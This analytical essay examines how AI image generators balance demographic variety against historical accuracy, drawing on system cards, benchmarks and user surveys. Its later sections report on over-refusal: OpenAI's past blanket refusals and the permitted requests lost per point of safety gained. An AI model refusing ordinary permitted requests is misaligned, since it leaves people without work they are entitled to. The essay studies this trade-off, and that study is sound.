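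Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use the system to exclude others. To show how far a target can move the results, they asked for 80% Black people in high-status jobs, and 86% of the people in the images had the darkest skin type. They tested only older generators and did not study how real users would pick a target. They also did not check whether words like "Asian" changed the clothes or background as well as the person.

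### How developers measure variety

Developers often measure variety without setting a target. One common measure is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory and describes how unpredictable a result is. For $k$ groups with shares $p_1$ to $p_k$, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$H = -\frac{p_1\log_2 p_1 + p_2\log_2 p_2 + \cdots + p_k\log_2 p_k}{\log_2 k}$$

A group with no members adds nothing. The result is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups have equal shares.

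In OpenAI's tests of prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the people from the GPT-4o generator were male and 21% were female. For DALL·E 3 the split was 86% to 14%. With two genders, $\log_2 k$ is 1, so a 79/21 split has an entropy of

$$-(0.79\log_2 0.79 + 0.21\log_2 0.21) \approx 0.74$$

OpenAI reports an entropy of 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. It doesn't set out the calculation, but it does describe measuring sets of images made from the same prompt. Suppose "a construction worker" gives 20 men and "a nurse" gives 20 women. The 40 people together have an entropy of 1 because they are evenly split, but each prompt has an entropy of 0. A low average therefore suggests that single prompts often give nearly all men or nearly all women.

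OpenAI's second measure gives a similar result. The "frequency of heterogeneous outputs" is the share of prompts that produce more than one value of a trait, such as both men and women, across 20 images. For gender, it was 46% for the GPT-4o generator and 35% for DALL·E 3. GPT-4o therefore produced 20 people of the same gender for 54% of prompts, each with an entropy of 0. For the overall average to reach 0.27, the other 46% must have averaged about 0.59, close to the figure for 17 people of one gender and three of the other. This suggests that most of the mixed prompts also produced mainly one gender.

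Counting the prompts that produce mixed results is a lenient test, because 19 men and one woman are enough to pass. The result also depends on the number of images per prompt. If a prompt produces a woman 5% of the time, the chance of at least one woman is about 64% in 20 images ($1-0.95^{20}$) and over 99% in 100.

Entropy has a different weakness. It rewards equal shares even when the real shares are unequal. A model that drew speech-language pathologists accurately, with 97.3% women, would score only 0.18 for that prompt. OpenAI says that no single balance is correct and that it doesn't expect its models to reach either end of the scale. But it also plans to use increases in entropy as a key sign of progress on gender, which pushes towards equal shares.

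### OpenAI's and Google's results

OpenAI's figures for race and skin tone, again for individuals, show a large change between its two generators:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o generator |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, Indian or Southeast Asian | 7% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% |
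| Dark skin | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts that gave more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Most of the new variety in race came from showing more Black people. Although entropy rose, the share of Asian people fell, mainly because East Asians dropped from 7% to 2%. Neither model produced a measurable share of Southeast Asians.

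The GPT-4o generator also seems to vary race within a prompt more than gender. Treating all its individuals as one set gives an entropy for race of about 0.53, which is not very far above the 0.36 OpenAI reports. The gap for gender is much wider. Perhaps job titles and other descriptions suggest a gender to the model more strongly than they suggest a race.

Google uses the reverse of OpenAI's second measure. It measures the share of prompts whose images all fall into a single category, so lower figures are better. Between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, that share fell from 50.00% to 15.48% for gender, from 25.89% to 19.66% for skin tone, and from 36.16% to 25.94% for age.

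Over the same set of prompts, the proportion of people who looked masculine fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%. The overall split does not reflect most of the improvement, which came from individual prompts that had started to show both men and women. Google warned of this problem, saying that a test with equal numbers of stereotypically feminine and masculine prompts can make a biased model look fair.

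A separate Google team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. The share of people who looked feminine rose from 30% to 36%, and the share with the lightest skin fell from 71% to 59%. The two darkest of the ten tones on the Monk scale still made up only 0.3% of the people. In Imagen 3's images, 86% of the women appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of the men.

OpenAI's 54% of prompts with only one gender isn't directly comparable to Google's 15%, because the companies used different prompts and Google doesn't say how many images it made for each one. OpenAI's 67% white also isn't directly comparable to the more than 96% that Balestri's 2026 audit found for a later OpenAI model. OpenAI used prompts such as "a doctor" and sorted people into seven racial groups, while Balestri sent bare prompts such as "a person" through the developer interface and used different software with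 its own racial categories. The later model may be less varied, but testing that would require running both models on the same prompts and labeling the results in the same way.

Results for DALL·E 3 show how much a test's set-up can matter. OpenAI found that 90% of the individuals it generated were white and 86% were male. Klassert and colleagues tested it on occupations and included prompts for groups. They found that about 43% of the people were white with English prompts, and that the split between men and women was roughly equal.

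### What users say they want

Researchers have rarely asked users which mix they would choose. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 people in the United States. Participants first estimated the share of men or women in six categories, which included CEOs, firefighters, nurses and thieves. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, helped hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one of the categories. The number of women in the images ranged from zero to ten, and the participant picked the most appropriate mix.

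Most people wanted a gender mix close to what they believed was true. Of all the answers, 26% matched the participant's estimate exactly, while only 5% favoured an even split and 12% wanted the less common gender to be in the majority. To match exactly, people had to remember one estimate out of 15, so 26% probably understates the support for realism. Another 14% wanted only the dominant gender, perhaps because they thought an image should show a typical example. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with low and high scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

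The preference was weaker for CEOs. Participants thought that 80% of CEOs were men, but on average they wanted the share of men in the images to be about 14 percentage points lower. The most common answer, given by 43%, was to keep men in the majority but show a smaller share of them than the participant believed was real. That is closer to the compromise in the last row of the doctor table than to strict realism.

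A developer who wanted to follow these preferences would also have to decide whether to match the mix people believe exists or the actual one. Participants thought about a fifth of CEOs were women, while Richter and colleagues put the share at roughly a tenth for the 500 largest US companies.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* reports a similar preference. Fewer than 5% of participants preferred images that reversed gender stereotypes, and most wanted either the real gender shares or a more even balance. Yet people who saw the reversed images showed less implicit bias about gender and brilliance than people who saw only neutral objects. Stereotyped images did not increase that bias. A developer who used reversed images to reduce the bias would have to show most users a mix they didn't prefer.

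The evidence on race is much thinner. Klassert and colleagues asked visitors to a website to compare sets of images from two generators at a time and judge how well the mix of gender and ethnicity fitted society's expectations. Across 459 comparisons, DALL·E 3 ranked first, and it also produced the most varied people. For English prompts, though, visitors slightly preferred Midjourney, which made about 70% of its people white. A small lead is weak evidence when so few comparisons are spread over five generators.

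Richter and colleagues don't think popularity determines what is fair. They accept that a developer may have good reasons to depart from what users expect, but want it to state those reasons openly. A developer that offered a menu of targets like Nizam and Davis's would still need to do so, because anyone who never opens the menu gets the developer's choice.

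## Whether images can be both varied and accurate

Google's attempt to vary the people in Gemini's pictures also produced Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Experiments since 2024 mostly support Raghavan's explanation, which implies that Gemini only failed to distinguish underspecified prompts from specified ones. If so, a generator that sorts prompts better could vary its pictures of doctors without giving up accuracy about the past, though the sorting is harder than it sounds.

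### What would count as a real trade-off

*A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) examines the trade-off between fairness and image fidelity, but its main idea can also be applied to variety and accuracy. A Pareto frontier is the set of best available settings, where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. A system that falls short of its frontier can still improve on both. One system that lost accuracy when it gained variety is therefore not enough to show that the two goals conflict, because it may have been short of its frontier.

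For a single historical prompt, variety and accuracy unavoidably conflict. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves mathematically that there is a trade-off between factuality and fairness, using measures based on accuracy and entropy. All popes have been men, for example, so an accurate set of pictures of popes has a gender entropy of 0. If 10 pictures in 100 show women, entropy rises to 0.47, but those 10 pictures are false.

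Variety and accuracy conflict because the same pictures have to meet both goals, and few people want variety in pictures of popes. But *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* tests the two goals on separate queries. Some ask about facts drawn from 19 real-world social statistics, and others describe subjective scenarios that call for diversity. A generator could do well on both by drawing only male popes and a varied mix of doctors.

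### What diversity instructions cost in DoFaiR

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy a generator loses when someone adds a diversity instruction to a historical prompt. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, covers 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, 600 used to test race and 156 to test gender.

GPT-4o proposed events from different periods and cultures for the benchmark, along with roles that people played in them. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants' race or gender. GPT-4o read the passages and labelled which groups were present and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct, so about 7% of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong.

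The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of representative people in each role. They then repeated the request with one of two additions. For race, these were a short request for people "from diverse racial groups" and a longer statement that anyone could have the role regardless of skin color or race. The FairFace classifier sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups.

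One of their measures is accuracy on which groups were present. A picture is right about a group if it shows a group that was there or leaves out one that wasn't, and the score is the share of the seven groups it gets right. Another measures excess diversity:

$$\text{excess diversity} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups really present}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

Suppose only white people took part in an event, but a picture of it shows white, Black, East Asian and Latino people. The picture's excess diversity is $(4-1)/7$, or 0.43. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, because it correctly shows white people and leaves out the three remaining groups.

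Both instructions asking for diversity made the pictures less accurate about race. DALL·E 3's accuracy fell from 64.90% to about 56.5% with either instruction, a loss of about 0.6 of a group per picture. Stable Diffusion's fell from 63.70% to 60.79% with one and 58.56% with the other. But even without either instruction, DALL·E 3 was wrong about roughly two and a half of the seven groups per picture.

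The low starting point is hard to explain. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts itself, which may have added some variety even in the untreated condition, but Stable Diffusion doesn't rewrite prompts and did no better. The classifier, FairFace, could be responsible for part of it, because one wrong label in a picture of ten people is enough to add a group that isn't there.

The accuracy measure can also give a higher score to a picture that many viewers would think is worse. If the picture of an all-white event shows only East Asian people, it is wrong about two of the seven groups and right about five, so it scores 71%, which is higher than the score for the picture with four groups. Meta's picture of American colonists as a group of Asian women would have benefited in the same way.

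Accuracy didn't always fall when variety rose. With a diversity instruction, 54.7% of the race cases became more varied, and 63.8% of those became less accurate. The other 36% did not, perhaps because several groups had taken part and the original picture had left some out.

Wan and colleagues report a much larger headline figure, that the instructions increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66%. This is the average of four increases for DALL·E 3, two for race (about 50% and 63%) and two for gender (both more than 300%). In the preprint, one of the gender results matches Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The race results, which show an average increase of about 57%, are more reliable.

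### Looking up who was there

Wan and colleagues first tried telling a language model to think step by step before the image model drew the picture. They considered this a failure. In some cases the language model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, but still followed the diversity instruction and produced a plan to change that in the image. For race, though, this step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

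Their own remedy supplies facts as well as reasoning. In its most successful version, it works like this:

1. A program takes the event and the role, and writes search queries about the participants' race or gender.
2. It retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and works out which groups took part.
4. The language model adds these facts to the image prompt, which still contains the diversity instruction.
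5. DALL·E 3 draws the picture from the longer prompt.

If the prompt concerns the delegates to the US constitutional convention, the language model should find through a search that they were all white men and add this to the prompt. DALL·E 3 then no longer has to infer whether "diverse" applies to them. In another version, the language model skips the search and uses information from its training.

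The table shows the results for race in DALL·E 3. Without any added instruction, accuracy was 64.90% and excess diversity was 18.98%.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy, "diverse racial groups" | Accuracy, "irrespective of" race | Excess diversity, "diverse racial groups" | Excess diversity, "irrespective of" race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.63% | 56.39% | 28.44% | 31.01% |
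| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% | 21.08% | 23.51% |
| Plus facts the model remembers | 66.09% | 60.89% | 21.95% | 26.28% |
| Plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 69.46% | 14.95% | 14.40% |

DALL·E 3 was more accurate with retrieved facts than it had been with no diversity instruction. Remembered facts were less reliable, and with the second instruction, using them worked slightly less well than step-by-step reasoning alone.

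The remedy probably works less well than the retrieval result suggests. Wan and colleagues wrote the remedy's search queries with the same method they had used to find the correct answers, and both relied on Wikipedia. Even with that advantage, the average picture was wrong about two groups in seven and showed one group too many.

DoFaiR also contains only historical groups. It shows that a system can ignore a diversity instruction when following it would make the image inaccurate, but not that the same system would still vary the people it draws for the prompt "a doctor". A system that drew only white men would also show no excess diversity in images of the constitutional convention.

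### Testing both kinds of prompt

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested image models for both variety and accuracy. Its benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts that leave race and gender open, such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "samurai". The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models and used a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures, to label the people.

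They borrowed two measures from search engines. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong there, and recall is the share of the groups that belong there that actually appear. If every "CEO" is a man, precision for gender is 1 and recall is 0.5. If a set of popes includes women, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. A combined score, called F1, is 0.67 in both cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

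Almost all the models had high precision and poor recall, meaning they mostly drew popes accurately but drew too narrow a range of farmers. The exception, Adobe's Firefly, had the best recall and the best combined score, but also the most over-correction. Its first place depends on counting the two errors equally. A developer who considers a Black Wehrmacht soldier much worse than a set of male CEOs would rank the models differently.

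Friedrich and colleagues then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. The crudest method added a random gender and race to every request, including requests for popes. In the more careful methods, the language model Llama 3 first completed a sentence several times about what genders and ethnic descent the face of, say, a pope could have. The system used the most common answers to choose which traits to vary. It then either steered the image model as it generated the picture or rewrote the prompt to include specific traits.

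Rewriting the prompt this way gave the best precision and recall of all the methods, and beat both Firefly and unmodified Stable Diffusion. This is the clearest evidence that Gemini's error was avoidable, because the rewriting made Stable Diffusion both more varied on open prompts and more accurate on fixed ones. The model can't already have been at the point where improving one would make the other worse.

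Sixty prompts is a small test, and some of the answers are debatable. The prompts listed as having a fixed race include "Roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria. They also include "Olympic medal winner", for no clear reason. A model that classified such prompts correctly could be marked wrong. A developer can also learn little from the clear cases, such as popes, about how well Llama 3 would sort the doubtful ones.

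Methods that don't check the prompt's meaning can still produce inaccurate images. *FairImagen* (2025) presents a way to reduce bias without retraining the model, and tests it on prompts where the historical facts determine the gender of the people shown. Most of the systems tested still drew mainly men, but FairImagen and a competing method added women, which was historically inaccurate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this error "overkill fairness" in *MMDT*, a broad set of safety tests. They found a trade-off between ordinary unfairness and overkill fairness in models that answer questions about images. Their main findings include no such trade-off for image generators, which were generally more unfair.

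### OpenAI's test of unwanted changes

OpenAI's test for "ahistorical and unrealistic bias" uses prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", so it covers more than history.

The score rose from 92% for DALL·E 3 to 97% for the GPT-4o generator, while the people in OpenAI's pictures for open prompts became more varied. This makes an unavoidable trade-off between variety and accuracy unlikely, although the two generators differ in too many ways to tell which difference helped.

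The test is internal, and OpenAI doesn't publish the full list of prompts or how many there are. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-4o generator "saturates" the test, scoring so close to the maximum that the test can barely detect further improvement. By design, the test excludes every group whose real members were mixed, such as the sailors in Nelson's navy.

### What five generators did with a fairness instruction

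Prompt rewriting worked well in DivBench partly because the rewritten prompt named the person's traits. Asking only for diversity gives much less predictable results, even on open prompts where no historical fact limits who the image can show.

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five generators for pictures of people in five occupations. They used a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a longer one that also asked the generator to depict one person, "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch", avoid stereotypes and use a realistic style. Each generator made 10 images per prompt, and human annotators labelled them. The table shows the percentages for the plain and longer prompts. The racial shares count only people labelled as Asian, Black or white.

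| Generator | Women among CEOs | Women among software engineers | White people among CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 10 → 40 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 100 → 60 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 0 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 90 → 30 |

Grok-2 went from no women to only women for both occupations, which reverses the stereotype but adds no variety in gender. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo replaced a set of white nurses with a set of Black ones, and white teachers with Asian ones. FLUX.1-dev produced a fairly even mix of software engineers but fewer female CEOs than before.

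With 10 images per prompt, chance could explain the smaller changes but not a change from none to ten. If a generator drew women half the time, about 98% of sets of 10 would contain between two and eight women.

The instruction may be the cause. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the paper's sample code requests one picture at a time. A generator that makes each picture separately has no record of the previous ones, so it can't balance them. It can only make each person look less stereotypical, which often means showing a CEO as a woman. Nizam and Davis avoided this problem by choosing the mix first and sending a separate prompt for each group.

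When Raza and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 plain prompts, between 60% and 100% of the people in the images were Asian, depending on the occupation, whereas OpenAI's own tests of the same generator produced mostly white people. OpenAI's automatic rewriting may have already added a diversity instruction to the plain prompts, in which case Raza and colleagues were adding a second one.

### How well models know the past

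Image generators can get history wrong even without a diversity intervention. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three open models. Each prompt combined one of 100 everyday activities with one of ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century".

The models often put modern objects into old scenes, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. To detect these errors automatically, the study used a language model to list objects that might wrongly appear, then a vote among three vision-language models to decide whether each was in the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest error rates, with errors flagged in 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images. These rates are approximate, since the automatic method agreed with human judgements 75% of the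 time.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had no historical records of race and gender that covered so many activities and periods, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible mix for each prompt. Where they could compare its estimates with real data, on education, farming and work, the estimates were off by an average of 4.64 points. But that check used continents instead of races, because the data had no racial categories.

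The model FLUX.1 Schnell showed more men than GPT-4o estimated in most activities, including cooking, for which GPT-4o estimated mostly women until the 20th century. For education in the 17th and 18th centuries, it showed too many women. All three models generally showed too many white people, but images of some activities, such as farming and religion, had sudden surges of people who weren't white. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suspect these patterns come from associations in the training data, since the activity seemed to matter more than the date.

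These estimates are a weak standard for race, because the prompts name no country. Most 17th-century farmers lived in Asia, but a white farmer is accurate if the user has France in mind. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić regard the balance between historical fidelity and wider representation as an open problem, and don't present the estimates as the correct way to depict the past. They cite research suggesting that users accept diversity more readily when its context is transparent and authentic.

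Their study also shows a limit to correcting images through the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its 17th-century scenes look like engravings. When the researchers asked for photorealism, 83% still looked like engravings. If a model's associations with a period are that strong, correct facts in the prompt may not change how the people are depicted either.

Newer historical tests tend to focus on objects and settings. The historical question in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) is whether an image reflects the technology, clothing, architecture and lifestyle of its period. A picture of the Continental Congress with accurate wigs might pass even if it showed delegates of the wrong race or gender. *FAGER* (2026) checks pictures for factual errors and sends corrections back so that a generator or editing program can try again. Its tests include 99 history prompts.

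A correction loop like that depends on a model that can detect mistakes. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests this ability with historical photographs, taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929, into which an image model has inserted 45 kinds of object from a later time. Spotting a person who doesn't belong is harder, because the make-up of a crowd usually has to be inferred, whereas an object such as a telephone has a date of invention.

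### Generators that search before they draw

In 2024, Wan and colleagues had to assemble their remedy from separate parts. Some commercial products now work similarly, including ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its thinking mode. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) names Google's Nano Banana Pro as another of the few commercial models that could search before generating an image, though only for text, not reference pictures.

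Researchers are extending the method. *Gen-Searcher* trains a model to search in several steps, rewarding it both for the finished picture and for writing a prompt with enough information to draw from. *ToolArtist* (2026) instructs a model to search for facts and reference images, condense them into a clear visual description, draw the picture and then review it. The review could catch a wrong face that the prompt failed to prevent.

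Searching can also introduce errors. A search for Vikings, for example, could easily return stills from a television drama. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, point out that search results are often full of people and things that are easily confused with the intended subject. Their system identifies the subject through text, checks candidate pictures against several sources, and then crops out a clean reference image. They built their test prompts from recent headlines, so the results don't show how well the system would handle a historical scene such as a medieval court.

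It is also unclear how much thinking mode has improved OpenAI's historical pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests for policy violations and biological risks, but no new result for ahistorical pictures. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed a card for version 2.6.

The April card suggests that the reasoning step in thinking mode can change what the user asked for. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22.0% of the pictures made in standard mode broke OpenAI's rules before any filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. This is useful for requests for violent images, but if a developer also told the model to favour variety, it could repeat Gemini's mistake despite doing better research.

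Search helps most when the historical record is clear. When the record is thin, the developer still has to decide which mistake to risk. Varying the race and gender of the people in a scene may add people who weren't there, while not varying them may leave out people who were. A generator that drew only white sailors in Nelson's navy would lack both variety and accuracy, because some of the sailors weren't white.

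## Whether racist and sexist output comes before other harms

Critics of diversity tuning and people who worry about AI catastrophes often assume that developers care more about racist and sexist pictures than about any other harm their generators can do. This assumption is hard to test because it combines two separate tasks. A developer may try to block a hateful picture that a user wants, such as an antisemitic caricature. It may also try to correct which people the model depicts when a user types only "a doctor".

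Google made much the same distinction in its 2024 report on Imagen 3, listing hate content under deliberate misuse and stereotypes under failures during innocent use. Developers mostly deal with misuse by filtering prompts and finished pictures. These filters don't change the model's defaults, because a picture of a white male doctor contains nothing to block. A company can therefore do a great deal about hateful requests and very little about stereotypes, or the reverse.

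### What the system cards report

Seven of the 14 tables in OpenAI's March 2025 card for the GPT-4o image generator are about demographic bias. Child safety, erotic content, illicit instructions, and violent, abusive or hateful images get one each. These counts would support the assumption that racist and sexist output comes before other harms if the number of tables measured concern. The bias section includes the test with the Founding Fathers, which the software developer Simon Willison thought was inspired by Gemini's failure.

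The number of tables is a poor measure of priority, though. OpenAI needed that many because it measured three traits in several ways, while it described its strictest rules in less space. It banned edits to uploaded photos of children, checked every upload against known child abuse material, and tuned a classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, deliberately accepting some false alarms. In a test, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it put in that category didn't belong there.

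Later cards look very different:

| Model and date | Demographic figures | Figures for forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3, 2024 | Yes | None, only a comparison with Imagen 2 in words |
| GPT-4o generator, March 2025 | Yes | Yes, by category |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | None | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | None | Overall rates only |
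| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | None | Yes, in nine categories |

Google's change is the easier one to explain, because Google seems to have stopped publishing any safety figures in its image model cards. The missing fairness figures are therefore little evidence of how it treats fairness in particular. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both list hate speech among the banned content, along with child abuse material, harassment and sexually explicit images, but give no failure rate for any of them. They do give many scores for picture quality, such as how well the model edits a character or draws an infographic. Both refer readers to the underlying language model's card for more detail on safety.

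The two cards recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes". Google had previously apologized for historically inaccurate images of senators generated by Gemini, but neither card reports how often the people in such scenes match the historical record.

Brevity explains OpenAI's change less well, because the company kept publishing results for other harms. Its April card has only overall rates, but its September card covers sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing and a mixed category. In both cards, OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, as the new danger.

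OpenAI may still test for demographic bias and keep the results to itself, perhaps because it thought they were poor or that the subject had become a liability after Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". No public evidence shows which explanation is right. But in 2025 OpenAI named the measures it would use to track progress on gender, and neither 2026 card gives a new value for them. Its recent cards therefore don't support the claim that OpenAI puts demographic bias first.

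### What the failure rates mean

For the September card, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them through the whole system. Each attempt could end with a harmless picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that reached the user. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the unsafe pictures that reached the user as a share of all attempts that didn't end in a harmless picture.

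| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
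| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

These rates don't prove that OpenAI cares more about hate (0.36%) than about sexual content (0.52%), or far more than about wrongdoing (2.86%). The last column reverses the order of hate and sexual content. Most of the hateful prompts produced harmless pictures, so the filters had little to block, whereas they stopped nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts. Judged by what got past the blocks, OpenAI's protection against sexual images was about five times better than its protection against hateful ones. This calculation is also rough, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures anyway.

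The counts behind these rates are also small. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category had, but the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages are one unsafe picture from 193 sexual prompts, two from 555 hateful ones and seven from 245 about wrongdoing. With those counts, one more unsafe picture from the sexual prompts would have doubled that rate to 1.04%, the same as Flare, the other model. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures between either new model and ChatGPT Images 2.0 in any category.

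Even with thousands of prompts per category, the comparison could mislead, because the tests may not be equally hard. Suppose a team tests its hate filter with 100 crude slurs and its fraud filter with 100 carefully disguised requests for fake documents. The hate filter will probably look better, whichever harm the company cares about more. A company especially worried about fraud might even write its hardest prompts for that category, and so publish its worst figure for the harm it took most seriously.

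None of the nine categories in this test covers defaults, so a generator could draw 100 CEOs, all of them men, without breaking any rule.

### Precautions against biological misuse

OpenAI's handling of biology is more revealing because the company had to decide how much protection to add based on limited evidence of danger. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert then checked the pictures and judged a few accurate enough that they might help.

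OpenAI responded by treating the generator as "high capability" in biology, a level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. It adapted its biological rules for images, and a safety model now applies them to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. If that model flags an image, generation stops. OpenAI tested the model on 772 risky images and reports that it did about as well as the equivalent monitor for text, but gives no rates. Human reviewers and other models with strong biological knowledge look for patterns of misuse afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find.

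For version 2.5, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests that it normally gives to language models. The generator had to draw a picture containing its working and its final answer, and the graders marked only the answer. Neither model reached the "high" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards.

So OpenAI kept checking every image for a danger that had fallen below the threshold in its own tests. It had also measured and reported demographic bias in 2025, but Balestri's audit still found a heavy skew towards white people in a later model. If preventing stereotypes had been OpenAI's first priority, it would probably have done more about this bias than about a danger below the threshold.

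There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. The biological check may have been easy to add, since OpenAI was already running a safety model over every image for other reasons. And a recipe for a toxin could kill people, so even a company that took stereotypes very seriously could reasonably take more care over it.

### OpenAI's looser rules of March 2025

When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it changed what users could request, which bears on whether it treats racial offence as the worst outcome. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour there, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower ones aimed at preventing real-world harm. She admitted that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)" to the people who write them.

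In one of Jang's examples, the model had been refusing requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian", which implied that looking more Asian was offensive in itself. Another example is the swastika, which OpenAI had decided not to ban completely because it also appears in educational and cultural settings. The company was working on ways to recognize harmful uses. Under the new rules, according to OpenAI's card, users could generate images of hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context as long as the images didn't clearly praise an extremist agenda.

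OpenAI also stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out instead, and allowed more violence in artistic or fictional scenes. When Furze compared the old and new generators in *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen*, the new one drew a war zone with wounded people that the old one had refused to draw. Nude images stayed off limits, and Jang wrote that OpenAI chose the stricter option where a decision affected minors.

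OpenAI relaxed its rules on swastikas and edits to racial features along with those on violence and public figures, but kept firm limits on sexual images and images of children. This suggests that avoiding racial offence was not its first concern. With the same launch, it published its most detailed measurements of whom the model shows by default. Allowing more offensive requests is consistent with monitoring stereotypes more closely if OpenAI treats the two as separate priorities.

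OpenAI's test results offer another way to check, by showing how many acceptable requests it was willing to lose in order to stop a bad image. The arrows show the change when the chat model may refuse requests on top of the filters, and dividing the loss by the gain gives a kind of price:

| Category and testers | Outputs within the rules | Permitted requests not refused | Points lost per point gained |
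|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic, human testers | 97.1% → 97.9% | 91.2% → 88.4% | 3.5 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, human testers | 91.4% → 95.2% | 91.7% → 79.5% | 3.2 |
| Erotic, automated tests | 99.0% → 99.2% | 87.5% → 85.9% | 8.0 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, automated tests | 95.9% → 96.8% | 88.9% → 82.1% | 7.6 |

Refusals and safety both rose much more for violent, abusive or hateful images, but the increase in refusals relative to the gain in safety was about the same for both kinds of content. This comparison is rough because OpenAI combined hate with violence and may not have chosen these rates deliberately, and rounding alone could put the figure of 8.0 anywhere between about 5 and 17. Still, it provides no evidence that OpenAI would accept more refusals for the same gain in safety in the category that includes hate.

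Competition may explain OpenAI's change just as well as principle does. The Decoder pointed out that rivals such as xAI were imposing fewer restrictions, which could have pressured OpenAI to do the same. Furze thought the motive was money. If either explanation is right, preventing racist and sexist output was probably not OpenAI's overriding concern.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

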